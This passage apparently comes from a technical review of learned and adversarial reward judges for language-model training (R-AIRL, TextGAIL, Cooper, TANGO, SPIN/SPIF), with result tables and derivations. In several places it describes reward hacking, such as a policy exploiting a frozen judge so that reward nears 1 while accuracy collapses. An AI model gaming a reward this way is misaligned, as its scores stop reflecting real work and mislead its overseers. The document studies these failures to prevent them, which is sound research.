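Finn and colleagues' formula could remove this dependence, since a language model can compute the probability of its own answer. The network would then learn log E, which measures how likely the expert is to write an answer and is a poor guide to quality. If the expert gives each token a probability of one half on average, a 100-token answer scores about −69 and a 300-token answer about −208, so ranking by log E would favour short answers. Supervised fine-tuning also estimates log E and does not need an adversarial loop.

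### R-AIRL's labels

R-AIRL, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, takes its name from AIRL but not its discriminator. Its judge is a plain classifier that neither includes the policy's probability nor separates out a potential, so AIRL's theorem doesn't apply to it. The reward is the logit. What makes the reward more reusable is a change in the labels:

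| Label | From the expert | From the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original reasoning | Reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer |
| Negative | Reasoning with errors inserted | Reasoning that reaches a different answer |

For school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, a program inserted the errors by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an intermediate one. For the other datasets, ChatGPT wrote plausible reasoning that led to wrong answers.

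Both groups now contain text from both sources, so the judge can no longer separate them by recognising the source. It now mainly estimates whether the reasoning is sound, a target that remains when the policy matches the expert. The labels can still be wrong, since flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier, but comparing answers with the expert's final answers amounts to using an answer key when those final answers are correct. This comparison limits the method to tasks whose answers a program can compare.

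An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K shows how much the labels matter. Reranking means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

| Labels | Policy's accuracy | Gain from reranking | Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | 4 points | 62% |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 8 points | 77% |
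| Answer agreement and inserted errors | 56% | 18 points | 85% |

Inserting errors did not improve the policy's accuracy but made the reward much better at ranking. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54 across the three versions, while the correlation with formatting ended at 0.11, down from 0.28. A developer who judges a reward only by the policy it trained could therefore miss most of its value for reuse.

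In the main experiments, the judge scored the whole answer once, every 15th token, or every token. The table gives the policies' accuracy with one score per answer, which usually worked best. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason consists of medical exam questions.

| Task | Policy | Fine-tuned | R-AIRL | Verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
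| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but the gains were large only on GSM8K. The verifier did better every time.

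### R-AIRL's reward outside training

Fanconi and colleagues then used each learned reward to pick the best of 16 answers from the policy it had trained. This gave higher accuracy than a random pick in 26 of 27 combinations of policy, task and scoring frequency. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the weakest GSM8K policy, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained with a score for every token. It raised that policy's accuracy to only 55.7%, far below what the same model reached in the table without reranking.

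Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is a stronger baseline than a random pick. The learned reward beat majority voting when there were few samples, but voting improved as the number of samples grew. Weighting each vote by the reward worked best overall.

A stricter test of reuse applied the judges to a policy they had never trained against. The judges came from Llama and Qwen3 runs on each of the three datasets, and they ranked answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. All 18 combinations improved accuracy, by up to 13.0 points. On GSM8K, judges trained on medical questions helped as much as judges trained on GSM8K. This suggests that the judges had learned to detect general signs of bad reasoning, or perhaps of careless or unfinished answers, more than anything specific to arithmetic.

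Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward could locate a mistake. They changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the largest drop in reward between neighbouring tokens. When the judge scored every token, this drop fell within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The highest figure they report, 86.1%, comes from judges that score every 15th token, where the chance rate is 56%.

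The labels should produce such a drop. An ideal judge's score for a token reflects how often reasoning that begins with the text up to that token belongs to the positive group, and that share falls at the first error. But the inserted errors were the same kinds as those in the judge's training data. For mistakes that models make on their own, Fanconi and colleagues give only individual examples.

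A classifier trained on demonstrations can rank answers without R-AIRL's labels. Sun and van der Schaar used one in *Inverse-RLignment* to pick among sampled answers, and RARO's critic can rank answers too. But if the classifier measures likeness to the expert, always choosing the highest-scoring answer selects some answers more often than the expert would. Suppose the expert picks A 80% of the time, the policy picks it half the time, and an ideal discriminator ranks 16 of the policy's choices. A gets the highest score whenever it appears, so it is almost always selected. Choosing among the samples at random, in proportion to their density ratios E / P, would come much closer to the expert's mix.

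Reranking also optimizes the reward far less strongly than training does. Picking the best of 16 answers can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely, so an answer that exploits the judge stays rare if the policy almost never writes it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, which helps explain why GAD's frozen discriminator failed. Fanconi and colleagues didn't test whether a new policy can be trained on a finished reward, as AIRL's was in the maze. Until someone runs that test, a developer who wants to train a second policy has better grounds for starting from the old judge and retraining it on the new policy's answers than for reusing it unchanged.

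## Judges that adapt without fixed expert examples

R-AIRL's judge departs from adversarial imitation because its labels depend on both who wrote an answer and whether it is right. Other judges depart further by learning without a fixed set of expert samples, so much of the experience from control tasks doesn't apply to them. Even with expert samples, the first attempts to apply adversarial imitation to text went badly.

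### The first attempts with text

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a text generator on a discriminator's score, the same year GAIL appeared. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient by changing a pixel slightly, but a word usually can't be changed slightly into another word. Yu and colleagues therefore treated the generator as a policy that chooses one word at a time and receives the discriminator's score as its reward when the text is complete. To rate a word in the middle of a text, they had the policy finish the text several times and averaged the scores.

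In SeqGAN's main test, a network with random weights generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens for the policy to imitate. The score was the average negative log-likelihood of the policy's own sequences under that network (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for likelihood training, the text version of behavioural cloning. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% of poems from likelihood training and 60% of real poems.

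The likelihood measure ignores diversity, so a policy that repeats one probable sequence scores very well. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Language GANs Falling Short* by changing the temperature, a number that divides a model's logits before it picks a word. Lower temperatures make probable words more probable. The score of a model with ordinary likelihood training improved from 9.40 at temperature 1 to 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 near zero, where the model writes the same sequence every time. The best adversarial method in their comparison scored 6.91.

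For a fairer test, Caccia and colleagues compared models on both quality and diversity across a range of temperatures. They combined the published improvements to SeqGAN and tried 300 configurations of the resulting system, but only a sixth as many configurations for likelihood training. Likelihood training still gave better quality at every level of diversity. The adversarial policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best adversarial models had the lowest learning rates and long pretraining, so they had moved little from the likelihood solution. Caccia and colleagues concluded that compounding error harmed text less than the difficulty of adversarial training did.

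### What pretraining changed

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) tried adversarial imitation again with pretrained models. The policy was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a model of similar size. TextGAIL replaced SeqGAN's policy update with PPO, which limits how far the policy moves in one step, and had the discriminator compare each policy text with a human one. It also added human texts to the policy's own training batches and gave them a constant high reward. These texts made up 30% of the batch at first and a smaller share later.

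They removed these parts one at a time on the task of writing a sentence that contains three given words. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, and BLEU-2 measures how much the model's word pairs overlap with those in reference sentences.

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU-2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.9 | 15.1 |
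| Discriminator scores one text at a time | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| No PPO | 111.1 | none reported |
| No human texts in the policy's batches | 132.6 | none reported |
| SeqGAN with pretrained models | 140.4 | none reported |

Pretraining alone was therefore not enough. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding human texts works much like behavioural cloning. That is probably why the human texts helped, so part of TextGAIL's stability comes from behavioural cloning, the method it was competing with.

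Human raters preferred TextGAIL to a fine-tuned GPT-2 by 60% to 35% on this task and by 61% to 23% on story endings. They had no significant preference on image captions or news sentences written without a prompt. A discriminator trained from pretrained weights picked the sensible ending of a story 79% of the time, but one trained from random weights did so only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

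Later methods have removed more obstacles. GRPO reduces the noise in the updates, and larger pretrained judges can assess much longer texts. *InitialGAN* (2022) beat likelihood training without any pretraining, so pretraining isn't strictly necessary. The paper names slow training as a remaining limit because the policy has to generate its text word by word, and GAD still has this problem. Loss of diversity also remains a risk, so anyone comparing an adversarial policy with a fine-tuned one should test both at several temperatures.

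### What corrects the judge

These discriminators all learn from fixed expert samples. Other adaptive judges learn from a verifier, human labels, or their own verdicts. The source of correction determines which lessons from control still apply.

| | Fixed expert samples | Verifier or human labels | The judge's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GAD, RAL, RARO | Cooper, TANGO, PRIME | Self-rewarding models |
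| Ideal judge's estimate | Density ratio | Probability that the answer is correct or preferred | No outside target |
| Where training can settle | The policy matches the expert | The policy gives only the best-labelled answers | Whatever the judge happens to prefer |
| Smaller or smoother judge | Reduces overfitting | Reduces overfitting when labels are few | Can't remove a bias |
| Old samples | Reduce forgetting but bias the ratio | Reduce forgetting, and the labels stay valid | Preserve old mistakes |

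VARL combines the first two sources, with a verifier for correctness and expert samples for style.

The density-ratio argument fails for a judge that learns from a verifier because the policy's probability cancels. Let c be the probability that answer x is correct, P the policy's probability of writing it, and J the judge's estimate of c. In a batch of the policy's answers, x contributes

P · [c · log J + (1 − c) · log(1 − J)]

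to the judge's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to J to zero gives J = c, whatever P is. An ideal judge of this kind keeps the same scores as the policy improves, so it gives the policy no reason to circle around an equilibrium. A real judge may still need retraining when the policy starts writing something new. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that many judges generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems and answer formats.

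If the judge's own estimate replaces c, every judge satisfies J = c, so retraining cannot reveal an error. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes self-rewarding models of this type, which evaluate the reasoning they write. They may still work if the model recognises good reasoning more reliably than it produces it, but only an outside test can establish that.

A judge can also adapt while its weights stay fixed. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 compare its own answers to a prompt with the policy's current answers and write a list of weighted criteria. GPT-5.2 then checked each policy answer against the list, and the weighted share of criteria it passed became the reward. Training on this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition-maths test, from 24.2% to 65.0%, while training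 with GAD raised it to only 27.5%. But the model also reached 62.5% when trained with a baseline judge that gave each answer a single score, so rewriting the criteria probably explains little of the lead over GAD. A more likely explanation is that GAD's discriminator, unlike GPT-5.2, could not check the mathematics.

### Cooper

*Cooper* (August 2025) shows how a verifier can keep a judge accurate. Its verifier, Math-Verify, is a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. On a benchmark of maths solutions, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions (its recall), because it often fails on unusual formats.

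Cooper therefore uses a learned judge for the reward and Math-Verify to train the judge. The judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that receives the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. Before the policy's training starts, the judge learns from about 58,700 solutions by 11 language models, all of them cases where Math-Verify and a larger language model agreed on correctness. Its accuracy on the benchmark was then 89.4%, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. Each training step has four parts:

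1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Cooper picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative example.
4. The judge trains to score the positive example above the negative one. Cooper skips problems that yield no valid pair.

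Cooper never uses the policy's own wrong solutions as negatives, because Math-Verify's rejections are unreliable. On the benchmark, 28% of the solutions it rejected (204 of 738) were correct. Excluding the policy's wrong solutions is an important difference from GAIL, where a new exploit enters the negatives as soon as the policy uses it. Cooper may work because the two examples in a pair share most of the policy's current wording, so the judge has little but the answer to tell them apart. In step 3, too, a rejection by Math-Verify is poor evidence that a rewrite is wrong, though the assistant's instructions make a wrong rewrite likely anyway.

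The experiments used 10,000 maths problems and compared Cooper with two alternatives, one that used Math-Verify as the reward and one that used the same judge but kept it frozen. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Policy | Before training | Math-Verify as reward | Frozen judge | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.6% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

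For the frozen judge with Qwen, the paper reports an average of 38.91%, but its five scores average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than reported. After about 120 steps, the reward from the frozen judge jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy fell. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the judge's accuracy on the benchmark stayed near 89.7%.

Cooper is strong evidence for retraining a judge that a policy would otherwise exploit, since the frozen judge it was compared with started from the same weights. It is weaker evidence for using a learned judge at all, because its lead over Math-Verify is only half a point for each model, which could be due to chance. Math-Verify also doesn't require training a second model.

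### Learning from outcomes step by step

Some judges learn from final outcomes but score individual reasoning steps. *RL Tango* (2025) introduces TANGO, whose judge is a language model that writes a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. The judge is trained by reinforcement learning and earns a reward when its overall verdict agrees with the answer key. The policy's reward depends on both whether its answer matches the key and the judge's step verdicts.

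Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the judge quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. A discriminator avoids this problem when it trains on equal numbers of expert and policy samples, but the judge's mix of correct and incorrect solutions depends on the policy. TANGO weights each class by one over the square root of its size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, the wrong ones have three times the total weight of the right ones, instead of nine times. On five competition-maths tests, TANGO improved average accuracy by a relative 25.5% over training on the answer key alone.

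*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related method, PRIME, which scores individual tokens. Each token's reward is the log of the ratio between the judge model's probability for that token and a reference model's, a formula from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). After each batch, PRIME trains the judge on whether the answers were correct. Because of this training, the sum of an answer's token rewards estimates its correctness, even though the formula resembles a log density ratio between expert and policy.

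*RL Tango* argues that PRIME's deterministic scores are easier to exploit than verdicts that vary from one sample to the next. Random variation can hide a small flaw in the judge from the policy, but if the judge favours a bad step on average, the policy still gains by taking it.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

SPIN, the best-known form of self-play fine-tuning, uses fixed expert answers rather than a judge's own verdicts. In each round, the current policy answers every prompt, and a new version trains to favour the expert's answer over the current policy's.

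SPIN has no separate judge, yet Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that it contains one. Suppose a policy maximises a reward r minus β times its KL divergence from the previous version. If the previous version gives an answer probability P, the best new version gives it

P′ = P · exp(r / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

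r = β · log(P′ / P) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so SPIN can drop it. The reward is then how much more likely an answer is under the new version than under the old one. Training the new version to separate expert answers from the old version's answers therefore trains the judge and the policy at once.

If each round of SPIN finds its exact optimum, the new policy P′ is proportional to P · (E / P)^(1/β), which is the old policy P reweighted by a power of the density ratio E / P. For β of at least 1, Li and colleagues prove that each round reduces the KL divergence between expert and policy to at most 1 − 1/β times its previous value. They also give a more general guarantee that the gap to equilibrium falls as 1/√K over K rounds. This guarantee requires a linear loss, bounded rewards, and a model able to represent both the expert and the true reward.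 It applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers use the last one.

Because this gap grows with the largest possible reward, Li and colleagues propose SPIF, which adds a penalty of strength c on squared rewards. The ideal reward becomes

(1 / c) · (E − P) / (E + P)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Since D is E / (E + P), this equals (2D − 1) / c, so it is VARL's reward D on a different scale. In practice, SPIF fits r to 1/c on expert answers and to −1/c on the old version's answers, with a further penalty for moving away from the old version.

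They trained three models on 50,000 chat examples. The table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense. The scores for SPIN and SPIF are from after three rounds.

| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuned | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIF's gains are consistent but small, and the theory explains them only loosely. The experiments set β to 0.001 and c to 2, so a reward of 0.5 would require the new version to make an answer e^500 times as likely as before. The bound on the reward therefore barely limits the policy, and most of the restraint must come from the low learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the old version.

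In a run of six rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving after the third. Li and colleagues interpret this as the limit of what imitation can achieve. That explanation fits the result, but these tests don't measure how closely the model matches the expert, so it could have stopped improving on them for other reasons.

### When nothing pulls the policy back

The two-action example shows what fixed expert samples contribute. The expert picks A 80% of the time, and the policy starts at 50%. Multiplying the policy's probability of A by the density ratio gives 0.5 · (0.8 / 0.5) = 0.8. The ratio is then 1 for both actions, so the policy stays at 80%. With β set to 2, SPIN's ideal update uses the square root of the ratio, so the policy approaches 80% more gradually.

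Without the expert, the judge in this example picks positive examples from the policy's own output. When A and B are equally common, it picks A 1.5 times as often as B. The policy learns to reproduce these picks, which multiplies its odds of choosing A by 1.5 each round.

| Round | Share of A, density ratio with β = 2 | Share of A, judge's own picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 60% |
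| 2 | 74% | 69% |
| 3 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 79% | 88% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% |

After three rounds, the two policies are almost identical. After ten, the odds under the judge's own picks are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This hypothetical example illustrates a missing restoring force. A real judge's preference might weaken as A became more common. A KL penalty would also limit the drift, but it would pull the policy back toward its starting behaviour, whether that was good or bad.

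The same multiplication appears in Li and colleagues' analysis of iterative preference training, where a fixed evaluator compares answers and each round starts from the previous round's policy. If the evaluator prefers A at odds of 1.5 to 1 and β is 1, their update produces the table's last column. The policy matches the evaluator's odds after one round, choosing A 60% of the time, and then moves past them. This contradicts their claim that every round brings the policy closer to those odds. Their proof assumes that the 60% policy earns the highest average reward, but always choosing A earns more.

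A developer can't tell from the odds alone whether B is healthy variety or a mistake, and needs a verifier, human labels or expert samples to judge whether the drift is harmful.

### Other differences from control

Language-model judges differ from discriminators in control systems partly because they have knowledge from pretraining, and this matters however the judge is corrected. That knowledge is usually an advantage, but if the policy starts from the same model, the two may share mistakes. A judge that learns from its own verdicts would then confirm the policy's errors.

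Li and colleagues' analysis and most of these methods treat a whole answer as one action. Compounding error and survival bias can return when an agent uses tools over many steps.

In control, the policy and discriminator rarely share weights, but SPIN and RARO both use one model as policy and judge. The developer then can't freeze the judge while training the policy, and that training can accidentally change the judge's standards. Periodically rescoring a fixed set of answers with the current judge would reveal such a change.

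Finally, many developers want a language model to do better than its examples. An ideal discriminator hinders this, as with the hacks in Countdown-Code, because it favours a mistake once the policy makes that mistake less often than the expert does. By contrast, an ideal judge trained on a verifier's labels keeps rewarding the right answer.
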